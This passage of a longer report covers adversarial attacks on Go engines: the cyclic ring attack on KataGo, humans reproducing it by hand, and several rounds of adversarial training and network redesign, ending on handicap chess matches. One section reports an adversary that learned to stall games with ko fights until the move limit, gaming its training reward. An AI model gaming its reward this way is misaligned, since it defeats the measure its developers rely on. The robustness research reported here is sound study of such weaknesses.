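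The attack worked better against some versions of KataGo than others. An adversary that could beat the strongest network without search also did well against a network from earlier in KataGo's training, but not against a very early one. Pelrine thought this was because the very early network played more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group, not because it judged the positions better.

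### A champion that loses to beginners

A member of the team who was new to Go played the cyclic adversary twice, once with each colour, and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on the online server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

These games were not a completely fair test, because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the adversary already did poorly against unfamiliar versions of KataGo.

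No single rating can describe these results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's score of 97.3% against KataGo with 4,096 visits means a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, so the adversary would have to be rated above 5,100, at least 1,200 points ahead of the best human. But its results on KGS would put it thousands of points lower. An Elo rating predicts results well only against opponents similar to those a player has faced. KataGo's rating comes mostly from games against other engines that play normal Go, so it is a poor predictor of results against an opponent that has trained on KataGo's mistakes.

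Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that rock-paper-scissors relations fade as players get stronger. The evidence is only partial, because one of the three players in this circle is a beginner at normal Go, and strong engines could still rank in a fairly consistent order among themselves. The result does show that an engine that beats every strong player can still lose to a weak one.

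### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network may count the liberties of a ring-shaped group several times and so rate the group as very safe. The network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. In an ordinary group the information stops at the ends, but in a ring it can travel all the way round to stones already counted, and the network may not detect the repetition.

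Wang and colleagues showed that the ring shape itself affects KataGo's evaluations. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the group formed a complete ring in one and had a gap in the other. In both positions, the same groups were alive or dead and the best moves were the same, and the score differed by a point at most. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

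They then compared the network's internal values for each pair. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, while earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when they compared the network with a later one trained on some ring positions. As a check, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out.

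This narrows where to look but does not prove Wu's explanation. The channels in layer 26 respond to rings, but the error may start in an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues observed these channels' values but did not replace them to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, as other researchers did with the channel that carries information about ladders in Leela Zero. They also did not test whether the network counts any liberties twice.

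A simpler explanation is that large rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo's network was trained on few of them. The wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo fit both explanations, because those programs also learned from self-play and use the same general type of network. If KataGo only lacks training examples, enough training on varied rings should remove the weakness. If the problem is how the network passes information between neighbouring points, a different type of network should evaluate rings more accurately, even without special training.

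## People playing the cyclic attack by hand, from 2023

The adversary that beat KataGo could look up KataGo's probable replies before choosing each move, which a person at a Go board can't do. The method was still simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat several engines with no computer help during play.

### Pelrine's games

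Pelrine is a strong amateur. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from early 2023, gives his rank when he was active as 6 dan and compares it to that of an international master in chess. A player of that level should almost never beat a top engine. FAR AI's *Human games* and the paper by Wang and colleagues give these results:

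| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games on KGS | 14 wins, 1 loss |
| JBXKata005 | Pelrine gave it 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won at each handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins, 3 losses |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

JBXKata005 was a customised KataGo unconnected with the research team. It held a 9-dan rank on KGS and was the strongest engine available to play there at the time. Pelrine captured the ring in all 15 games but lost one of them because the engine had enough points elsewhere. If he had a 10% chance of winning each game by ordinary play, he would win at least 14 out of 15 about once in seven trillion 15-game series.

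The nine-stone game is even more striking, because a professional who received nine stones would win practically every game, whoever the opponent was. Pelrine was much weaker than JBXKata005 by any normal measure, whereas Martin Müller, who gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones in 1998, was much stronger than that program.

KataGo's 100,000 visits were also far above the roughly 128 at which Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best human. The network Pelrine beat in that game was newer than the one the adversary had trained against, and at least as strong. David Wu had prepared it for a tournament. A single published win at this setting shows that a person can do it, but not how often. The score against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits gives a rough win rate, but it comes from only nine games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

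Pelrine did far better against Leela Zero than the adversary, which had won only 6.1% of its games against that engine. Leela Zero searched more deeply against the adversary, but Pelrine probably had a real advantage. He knew what the moves were for and could change course when Leela Zero did something unexpected.

### The plan, and a game against KataGo

A person follows the same stages as the adversary, with some practical advice from the essay and from Wang and colleagues:

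1. Give the small inner group just enough room to live, so that the engine can't save its ring by capturing it. Stones that look dead can also serve.
2. Get the engine to complete the ring.
3. Surround the ring only loosely, but make sure that it can't connect to the engine's other groups.
4. While filling the ring's liberties, take enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. The engine will mostly play elsewhere too, often small, safe moves of the kind engines choose when they are far ahead.
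5. Close in once the engine can no longer save the ring.

The second step matters because KataGo's error disappears if the ring has a gap, even when the inner group is still shut in, as Wu noted in a comment on the essay.

A player who counts liberties may think the fourth step is hopeless. In an invented example, Black's ring has 12 liberties and White's surrounding group has 6, with none shared. If both sides fill liberties in turn, Black captures first by a wide margin. But if White starts and Black plays its first six moves elsewhere, the ring is down to 6 liberties with White to move, and White wins the race by one move. The essay advises readers to start filling liberties even if the race appears lost.

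Pelrine's win over KataGo with 100,000 visits followed the plan closely. He played White and had built the inner group, towards the upper right, by move 36. At move 95 he reached a position where Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, so KataGo completed the ring without making a mistake. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, but KataGo could still have defended it. By move 210 none of the black stones in the upper right could escape, and KataGo resigned.

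A player using this plan has to judge the race himself, because the engine's behaviour gives little sign of when the race is over. In one of the games against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer be saved at move 189, although it still had several liberties. The engine played on for nearly 50 moves before resigning.

The plan can also succeed despite errors. In the nine-stone game, the engine's handicap stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the setup slightly harder. By move 141 he had encircled the ring, but with so many gaps that the engine could easily have made a living group inside or captured important stones. It did neither, and resigned after move 227. Mezha.Media, citing the Financial Times, quotes Pelrine as saying that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

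### What happened when other players tried it

Amateurs were already experimenting in late 2022, before Pelrine's results became widely known. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a discussion on the Online-Go server's forum, one member drew the steps in diagrams but added that forcing KataGo to form a big ring was a separate question. Another member tried it and got KataGo to let a large group die, but still lost the game. He concluded that he had to pay more attention to the rest of the board and make sure the group was big enough to decide the result.

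Then a third attempt succeeded, against a KataGo engine with 50 playouts a move. A reply in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion started by RobertJasiek, gives the winner's rank as 5 kyu, about ten ranks below Pelrine. Jean-loup Gailly had the same rank when he was beating HandTalk while giving it 20 stones, but HandTalk was a weak program. Wang and colleagues put their KataGo network among the world's top 500 players with only 8 visits, so an engine using 50 with a similar network would play at a professional level. The game used Japanese rules, so the win did not depend on the scoring rule behind the pass attack.

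This was one game at a low setting, so it is little evidence of how often a 5-kyu player would succeed or how much search such a player could overcome. But it counts against the essay's claim that its readers probably couldn't beat the engine themselves.

In an April 2023 YouTube video, the Go teacher Nick Sibicky, a strong amateur, used the attack to beat one of the top programs. A commenter in *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a MetaFilter discussion of the video, disagreed with readers who compared the attack to a beginner confusing a poker expert. The commenter wrote that a player has to work to lead the engine into forming a ring, using very artificial moves, and that playing unexpectedly badly isn't enough.

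The reports from Asia are less detailed. In the comments on the essay, a member of Wang's team linked to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. Another video by this user showed positions with rings that KataGo and two strong Chinese engines, Fine Art and Golaxy, all misjudged. The team member cautioned that these were only test positions, and that a player might not be able to reach them from an empty board. Somebody soon did so against Fine Art. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) links to wins by other enthusiasts over Fine Art and the open-source engine Sai. Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team had also beaten KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by hand.

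Another comment on the essay says that Chinese and Japanese players had tested the attack on Fine Art and that it worked, but names no players or games. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* noticed people apparently using it on Fox, a large Chinese server. There seem to be no published accounts from Korean servers.

People are more likely to post a win over a top engine than a loss to one, so the posted wins can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do make it hard to argue that the attack depended on Pelrine's skill or on a quirk of the engines he chose.

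### Is an engine that loses this way superhuman?

The essay's title says that there are probably no superhuman Go engines. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported that the flaws cast doubt on that label. Gleave and colleagues kept it, arguing that an engine can be better than the best professionals in ordinary play and still do worse than an amateur in certain situations.

Part of the early argument was about the essay's original description of Go as "unsolved". Several readers objected that Go had never been solved, because in game theory a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known. The author agreed to change the title.

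The case against calling these engines "superhuman" is that people usually take the word to mean humans can no longer win. Lee Sedol had called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", but an amateur then beat one in 14 games out of 15. A human champion who lost twice to the same trick would also adapt before the third game, while an engine with a fixed network will keep losing to it until somebody retrains or reprograms the engine.

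One commenter on the essay thought it misleading to describe this as humans beating the engine, because a computer had found the strategy after a great deal of training and people were only carrying it out. The author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get the credit for their wins. Nobody can memorise a winning reply to everything an engine might do, so the player has to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions.

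The reply is convincing about the credit, since Pelrine beat engines that the adversary had never trained on. The objection is stronger about what people would have found unaided. Wu recalled in RobertJasiek's discussion that programmers had noticed by about 2020 or 2021 that engines misjudged rings. He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, and all of them made the same error. But nobody is known to have turned this into a way of winning before a program did. Players were unlikely to stumble on it, because by Wu's estimate large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than one normal game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

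The best evidence for still calling the engines superhuman is their record against people who play normal Go. Lantz, in *go lives*, quotes an account of casual games on Fox in which Fine Art gives professionals two stones, worth about 18 or 19 points, and still wins around 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues also point out that people can play an engine repeatedly and adjust while it stays the same, so their results against it may overstate their strength. This is a fair objection to using such games to measure a player's general strength, but a weaker defence of the engine, because anyone who downloads KataGo gets the same kind of fixed opponent.

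KataGo can reasonably be called superhuman in ordinary games, but Pelrine's games showed that a person could reliably beat the networks of that time.

### Which later variants people could learn

The original approach kept working against engines that had not trained on rings. Pelrine used it to beat FAR AI's vision transformer, an engine with a different type of network, when it was searching 65,536 visits a move. According to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*, he had set up a square inner group by move 56, started filling the ring's liberties around move 176, and made the capture certain at move 208. FAR AI rated the engine as about equal to the strongest professionals when it searched half as much.

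KataGo became a harder target, because in December 2022 its developers began to include ring positions in its training. FAR AI responded with new adversaries, and Pelrine tried to copy what they did. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes his wins in 2024, all against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023:

| Attack | KataGo's visits when Pelrine won | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
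| Gift attack | 1 | Several at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous cyclic attack | 512 | More than 20 attempts needed |
| Big cyclic attack | 4,096 | 2 |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. The rules of these games forbid any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board, so KataGo can't recapture. The attacker's nearby group, which should have died, can then make two eyes.

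In his win, Pelrine prepared three places where this could happen, and KataGo gave him stones at moves 193 and 215. At 256 and 512 visits he easily built the same kind of position, but KataGo never gave him the stones. The adversary program succeeded in 91% of games at 512 visits. FAR AI suspects that the values of moves all over the board have to be finely balanced, so that KataGo rates giving up the stones above its alternatives but doesn't search that area deeply enough to see what follows. A person has no practical way to judge that balance.

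The continuous cyclic attack needs a ring around an inner group of a particular shape. Pelrine learned to produce the shape, but in several failed attempts KataGo detected the danger in time. In the game he won, he distracted it at move 277 by threatening to cut off the tail of the ring, a valuable capture in itself, with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have lost the whole ring, so KataGo played elsewhere and Pelrine took the tail. KataGo could still have saved the rest of the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the inner group. It played elsewhere again at move 280, and Pelrine's next move decided the capturing race.

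The big cyclic attack was easier, although KataGo searched eight times as many positions. This attack uses a larger ring, and Pelrine gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that KataGo would have to look further ahead to find the danger. KataGo's last chance came at move 232, when it could have attacked Pelrine's group in the upper left and forced a seki, which would have given it time to capture another of the surrounding groups. It missed this and resigned after Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

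FAR AI concluded that people can learn the big cyclic attack much more easily than the continuous one, and could probably use it against deeper searches. Some of the difference may come from practice, since Pelrine had already played more than 20 games against the same network. FAR AI's program had developed the attack against a newer KataGo network from May 2024, but Pelrine chose the older network to compare the difficulty of the attacks. His win therefore doesn't show whether a person could have beaten the newer network.

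## Attempts to remove the weakness from Go engines, 2023 to 2026

The KataGo network that Pelrine found so hard to beat in 2024 had trained on ring positions for a year. KataGo's developers wanted to fix the weakness without redesigning the engine. Researchers also tried more drastic remedies, training an engine against a series of improving adversaries and replacing the type of network it used.

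### KataGo's training on ring positions

Large rings are so rare in self-play that KataGo gets little practice with them. David Wu's remedy, similar to the one for the flying dagger, was to start some training games from hand-written positions that already contained a ring. KataGo played both sides from there.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that from December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions Wu had based on the original adversary's strategy. He added more positions as Go players online found other kinds of ring, and the share of games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

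Ring training worked well against the original adversary, which had won every game against KataGo's 2022 network when that network played without search. By May 2023, KataGo's latest network won 94% of its games without search against the same adversary. The strongest network of December 2023, which had about 3.3 times as much ring training as the May network, never lost to the adversary.

But that adversary could not adapt. When Wang and colleagues trained it further against the May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, then did the same with later networks:

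| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's share of KataGo's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

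The last column gives the total computing used to produce each adversary, including the earlier versions it developed from, as a percentage of the total used to produce the KataGo network.

The continuous adversary is so named because the researchers kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's newest network over several months. It won 27% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The original adversary had won 72% against the 2022 network, even when that network used about 150 times as many visits, which shows that the ring training had helped.

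The continuous adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's rings varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack it, so an adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

### How the gift attack works

Tseng and colleagues looked for a different kind of weakness by taking an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and training it against the December 2023 network.

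During training, the adversary learned an unwanted way to win. It prolonged games with ko fights, in which the players take turns capturing single stones, until the game reached the 900-move limit and the computer scored the board as it stood. The researchers began counting these games as losses for the adversary, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. The stalling stopped after they made the penalty larger than the one for losing the whole board.

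The adversary eventually learned to make KataGo give away two stones. A simplified version needs only three points in a row, with KataGo's white stone on the middle point and both end points empty. Black stones occupy all the other points next to the left and middle points, and white stones occupy all the other points next to the right point.

1. White plays on the left point. The two white stones now have a single liberty, the right point.
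2. Black plays on the right point and captures both.
3. White wants to play on the middle point again, which would capture Black's new stone. But this would leave one white stone in the middle and the other two points empty, exactly as before step 1, and the rules forbid repeating a position of the whole board.

White could have connected the middle stone to the other white stones by playing on the right point at step 1. In the adversary's games, the capture also revives one of the adversary's dead groups. The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo had trained with the repetition rule and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

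Wu found that the network's output in these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. He thought the network had probably overgeneralised from ordinary games, where similar shapes occur fairly often but the moves come in a different order and the rule makes no difference.

The gift attack takes only about three plies, so a modest search can expose it. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. A ring is harder to deal with, because the attacker can arrange for KataGo's decisive mistake to come many moves before the capture.

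The gift adversary won no games against KataGo's 2022 network, even when the network used only 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions the adversary produced. They apparently had the same weakness, but the adversary had learned to lead only the December 2023 network into such positions.

### A second round of training, and a bigger ring

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0% (no wins in 200 games), and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. KataGo learned much faster than in its first training on rings, which had taken several hundred million training steps to reduce the original adversary's win rate substantially.

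Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network, starting from the version that had beaten the May 2023 network. The additional training took 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the computing used to train its opponent. This "big" adversary surrounds larger, more elongated rings. It won 56% of games at 65,536 visits and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

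The 56% win rate is about twice the continuous adversary's rate against the December network, but this doesn't mean that the extra training had made KataGo worse. The big adversary was also the stronger attacker against the December network, winning 35% of games at the same number of visits. It may have done better against the May network because it had trained against that network. The researchers guess that the continuous adversary happened to settle on a narrow type of attack that was hard to improve.

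### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wanted the best engine for ordinary play, so they spent very little of its training on rings. Tseng and colleagues tested how far an engine could get with much more of it, and against attacks that kept changing. They started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. They trained the KataGo network with a mixture of games, 82% against itself and 18% against the latest adversary. The adversary did not learn during this step. They stopped when KataGo's win rate against it no longer rose.
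2. They trained the adversary further against the improved network, which now stayed fixed. They stopped when the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it had used up its computing budget.

The self-play games were meant to preserve KataGo's general strength, but the final network lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits. Its estimated rating was about 107 points lower, though still far above any human's.

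KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It almost never reached 100%, even though every adversary played very badly by normal standards. With 8 visits, the final network still lost about a quarter of its games to the adversary it had just trained against.

The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 V100 days of computing, about 18 times the 282 days that the nine rounds of defence took. This limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

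The final network beat all the adversaries it had trained against, so they tested it with three new ones:

| Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Share of the network's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Stalling adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The ninth adversary came from the last attack round, and the network never trained against it. The researchers trained the atari and stalling adversaries separately, without using any of the intermediate KataGo networks, much as an outsider would attack a finished engine.

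All three still captured rings. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries had mainly changed the group inside the ring. The second adversary made it very large, the seventh and eighth used shapes with kos, and the ninth settled on a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues write that a person who knew how to beat one of the attacks could almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group in time. But KataGo had to learn each version largely from scratch.

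Some of the middle rounds made the defence look better than it was. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against their target networks when these used 16 or more visits. But the ninth adversary later beat all of these networks, even at high visit counts. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on a poor version of the attack, so their failure was weak evidence that the networks were safe.

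The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's own December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. KataGo's developers had defended that network differently, so the two training methods must have left some of the same weaknesses.

### The atari attack and the effect of more search

The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, one move from capture. It also gets KataGo to build a long ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two parallel pairs of adjacent stones with a one-point gap between them. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points in the gap, the owner connects the pairs by playing on the other, so players normally consider the shape very safe.

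Near the end of the attack, the ring has almost no liberties except those inside the joints. The adversary plays into one of the joints, and KataGo makes the usual connecting move. That move fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

At 512 visits, KataGo kept making the mistake of connecting a bamboo joint, a move that is right in nearly every other position. At 4,096 visits it rarely did, and the adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. The win rate of the stalling adversary, which opens the game by passing several times, fell almost as steeply.

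The atari, stalling and gift adversaries all searched 600 positions a move against KataGo's 512, so they might have won because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the adversaries' search. At 64 positions a move, the three still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and with no search they won between 13% and 29%.

More search should help any engine, even against a copy of itself. The researchers therefore compared how quickly each adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more with the decline for a copy of the same KataGo network that kept a fixed number of visits. The atari and gift adversaries' win rates fell quickly by this standard. KataGo needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest ring attacks than to beat the copy.

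It is unclear why some attacks still work against deep search and others don't. Neither the ninth adversary nor the atari adversary had trained against more than 512 visits, but the ninth still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The ninth had used over five times as much computing, counting its predecessors, and had started from an adversary that already worked against deep search. But the stalling adversary had started from the same one, and its attack still weakened against deeper search.

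The atari adversary's 4% win rate also does not show that the defence is safe at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search.

### A vision transformer learns the same mistake

The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked was convolutional, so it mainly passed information between neighbouring points. If this made it miscount a ring's liberties, as Wu had suggested, a different type of network should judge rings better.

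Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a type of network originally developed for images. Their version divides the board into squares of two by two points, and in each layer every square can draw directly on information from every other. They gave it the same inputs as KataGo but trained it entirely on games it played against itself. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network, but with enough search it played at the level of the strongest professionals.

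Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits, a low rate like those against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This training took 409 V100 days, compared with 563 for the transformer itself, a much higher ratio than in the attacks on KataGo.

The researchers also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of losing the vulnerability as they improved. The transformer was somewhat stronger by the time it became vulnerable, which suggests a slight advantage. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network, so the weakness it exploited was not peculiar to transformers.

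The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might judge rings better. To test whether board size was the problem, Tseng and colleagues built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer on average gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits the transformer also judged the complete ring correctly. Because it could handle nearly the same position when the ring had a gap, the problem probably wasn't just a failure to connect distant parts of the board.

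### A mixed network loses less often

A year later, a mixed design appeared more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues proposed ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The convolutional blocks are meant to recognise local shapes, which the transformer blocks then relate across the board.

They first compared designs with six blocks on a 9-by-9 board, measuring how often each beat a set of KataGo networks. An all-transformer network won 39.9% of its games and an all-convolutional one won 54.6%. The best mixture, with a transformer block after every two convolutional ones, won 60.8%. A network with the same number of each kind of block, but with a transformer block first, won only 43.9%.

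For full-size Go, the researchers trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human amateurs. One was entirely convolutional, and the other was a ResTNet with three transformer blocks. They tested both on positions from 24 games that the original cyclic adversary had played against KataGo. In each position a ring had already formed, and the network had to save it and win. The adversary played each position 30 times against each network, for a total of 720 games per network.

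| Test | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in judging which stones in the ring games would survive | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The second row shows mean squared error, so lower is better. For the ladder test, Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict from the network's internal values whether the fleeing stones would escape. An uncertain prediction counted as wrong, so guessing would not necessarily have scored 50%.

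The two networks trained on the same games and had the same number of blocks, which makes this a good comparison of their designs. But the stated margin of error on the loss rates, about three percentage points, is probably too small, because the 720 games came from just 24 positions, and games from the same position are less informative than games from different ones.

### Do the two studies disagree?

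Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause of the weakness, whereas Ju and colleagues reduced losses by two thirds by changing the network. The two groups measured different things. Ju and colleagues' network, ResTNet, faced an adversary that had trained against KataGo but not against ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well in a test of that kind, losing only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary. It lost most of its games only after the adversary had trained against it.

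The ResTNet study did not include an adversary trained against ResTNet, so the 23.91% for ResTNet is not comparable with the 78% for the transformer. It isn't directly comparable with the 2.5% either, because ResTNet's games began with a ring already on the board, while the transformer's began on an empty board and the adversary first had to get a ring to form.

The studies suggest that a better design can make a network misjudge fewer rings. This helps against an opponent who uses a known version of the attack, but much less against one who can play thousands of games against the engine to find a version that still works.

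### Why the weakness is so hard to remove

Tseng and colleagues thought the most likely remaining cause was self-play, in which both copies of the engine tend to avoid or misjudge the same positions.

The ResTNet experiment complicates this explanation. Its convolutional network was trained only on human games, but it lost 70% of the games that began with a ring. It was much weaker than KataGo, which may account for some of the losses, but an amateur can usually find the right defence in such positions. Human games also contain very few large rings, so the two kinds of training may fail for the same reason.

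In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an article adapted from an interview on the podcast All Things Go, Wu attributes the weakness partly to the rarity of relevant training examples. He adds that rules that work for ordinary groups can fail for a group that loops back on itself. One of these rules concerns false eyes. A false eye looks like an eye, but the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. Players usually check the four points diagonally next to the eye, and if the opponent controls two or more, the eye is probably false.

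This rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon. The group has two eyes that both look false, but it forms a loop, so each half of the group borders both eyes. The opponent can't play in either eye, because a stone there would have no liberties and would capture nothing, so the group is alive. The usual rule underrates this loop, while KataGo overrates the one in the cyclic attack. Both mistakes could come from treating a loop as an ordinary group.

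Wu's main argument about the defence is that there are too many kinds of ring fight to cover with examples. The result can depend on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share any, how large their eyes are, whether there is a ko, and how many groups are fighting. Even ten such features with three possible values each would give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations.

An adversary needs to find only one combination that the training has missed, and KataGo's volunteers can supply only a limited number of examples. In one week in July 2026 they produced about 133,000 training games, according to KataGo's training site. If 0.3% of these had started from ring positions, that would have been about 400 games.

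The experiments fit this argument well. Each round of training largely stopped the attacks it included, but the next adversary found another variation that KataGo had not learned to handle. Network design also matters to some extent, since ResTNet did better than a convolutional network with the same training. Lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because a person can learn the principle from a few games, as Pelrine did, and apply it to rings of other shapes. Wu thinks networks need far more examples than people do because they learn by covering many variations until they are mostly right.

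Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to train adversaries with less computation, so that an engine could practise against many more of them. They also propose training the engine against a varied group of opponents, or letting it keep learning while someone is attacking it. These methods might produce more of the missing examples, but the researchers did not test them.

### KataGo in late 2026

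In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that with ring training, KataGo now correctly judges the "vast majority" of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in every position of this kind.

The newest KataGo network in the experiments by Tseng and colleagues dated from May 2024, and the engine has changed a great deal since then. A larger type of network appeared that month and was much stronger for the same number of visits. In April 2026 KataGo's developers released an even larger one, trained by a contributor and the company ZhiziGo, and in July it was the strongest network with a reliable rating on the project's site. But the site bases its ratings only on games between KataGo networks, so a higher rating does not show that a network handles rings better.

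KataGo then began to adopt transformers as well. Its release notes of 25 May, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training them, though the playing program could not yet use them. By early August the project had released transformer networks that the program could use. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reported much stronger analysis at about the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". It gave no figures and did not mention rings.

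These networks may well handle rings better, since Ju and colleagues found that transformer blocks helped. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer still had the weakness, which is a good reason to doubt that the new design has removed it. Playing the old adversaries against the new networks would not settle the question, because KataGo has already trained on those adversaries' methods. Researchers would need to train a new adversary against one of the 2026 networks. That would take some programming as well as computing time, because the software Tseng and colleagues used for their attacks could not run even the larger networks of May 2024 without further work.

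## Handicap matches, 2007 to 2026: what anti-computer play still achieves

By 2007 an even match between a grandmaster and a top chess engine revealed very little. An engine that wins every game could be 500 rating points stronger or 1,500. Handicaps made the result uncertain again, which gave people a reason to play. The size of the handicap needed for a close match also became a measure of the gap in strength. Chess players call these handicaps "odds", as in pawn odds or knight odds.

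In an even game, an anti-computer player has to gain an advantage, and so looks for positions that the engine misjudges. A player with a head start doesn't need such positions, as long as some of the advantage is left when the game ends.

In chess, the usual method is to trade pieces. By Shannon's values, a player who starts a knight ahead has 39 points of material against 36. If the two sides trade queens, rooks, bishops and one knight each, the player has a knight and eight pawns against eight pawns. The lead is still three points, but the engine has almost nothing left to create threats with.

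Go players can't trade pieces, but they can settle parts of the board early, which leaves the engine fewer places to catch up. A player who starts 18 points ahead and loses a tenth of a point on every move is still three points ahead after 150 moves. But the player can lose 20 points in a single fight, and so has good reason to avoid fights even when they look favourable.

### Rybka as opponent and as assistant

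Around 2007, when Rybka was the top chess engine, a one-pawn handicap was roughly enough to make a fair contest between it and a grandmaster. In March 2007 it played eight games against Jaan Ehlvest, starting each one a pawn down, and won 5½–2½. In 2008 it drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili, who had an extra pawn and the first move, and lost 4½–3½ to Vadim Milov in a match that mixed several handicaps.

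Six years later Rybka was well behind the best engines, and two grandmasters used it as an assistant. In July 2014 Daniel Naroditsky played Stockfish 5 with the help of the 2008 version of Rybka. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, he gives Rybka's rating as about 3,050 and Stockfish's as 3,290, so Rybka alone would have had an expected score of about 20%. He hoped a human could make up some of the difference, and wondered whether people could still outwit engines in some types of position.

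He lost the first game after following Rybka's top suggestion on move 15. Stockfish replied with a pawn move that locked the queenside and won a pawn White could no longer defend. Rybka had greatly underestimated that reply.

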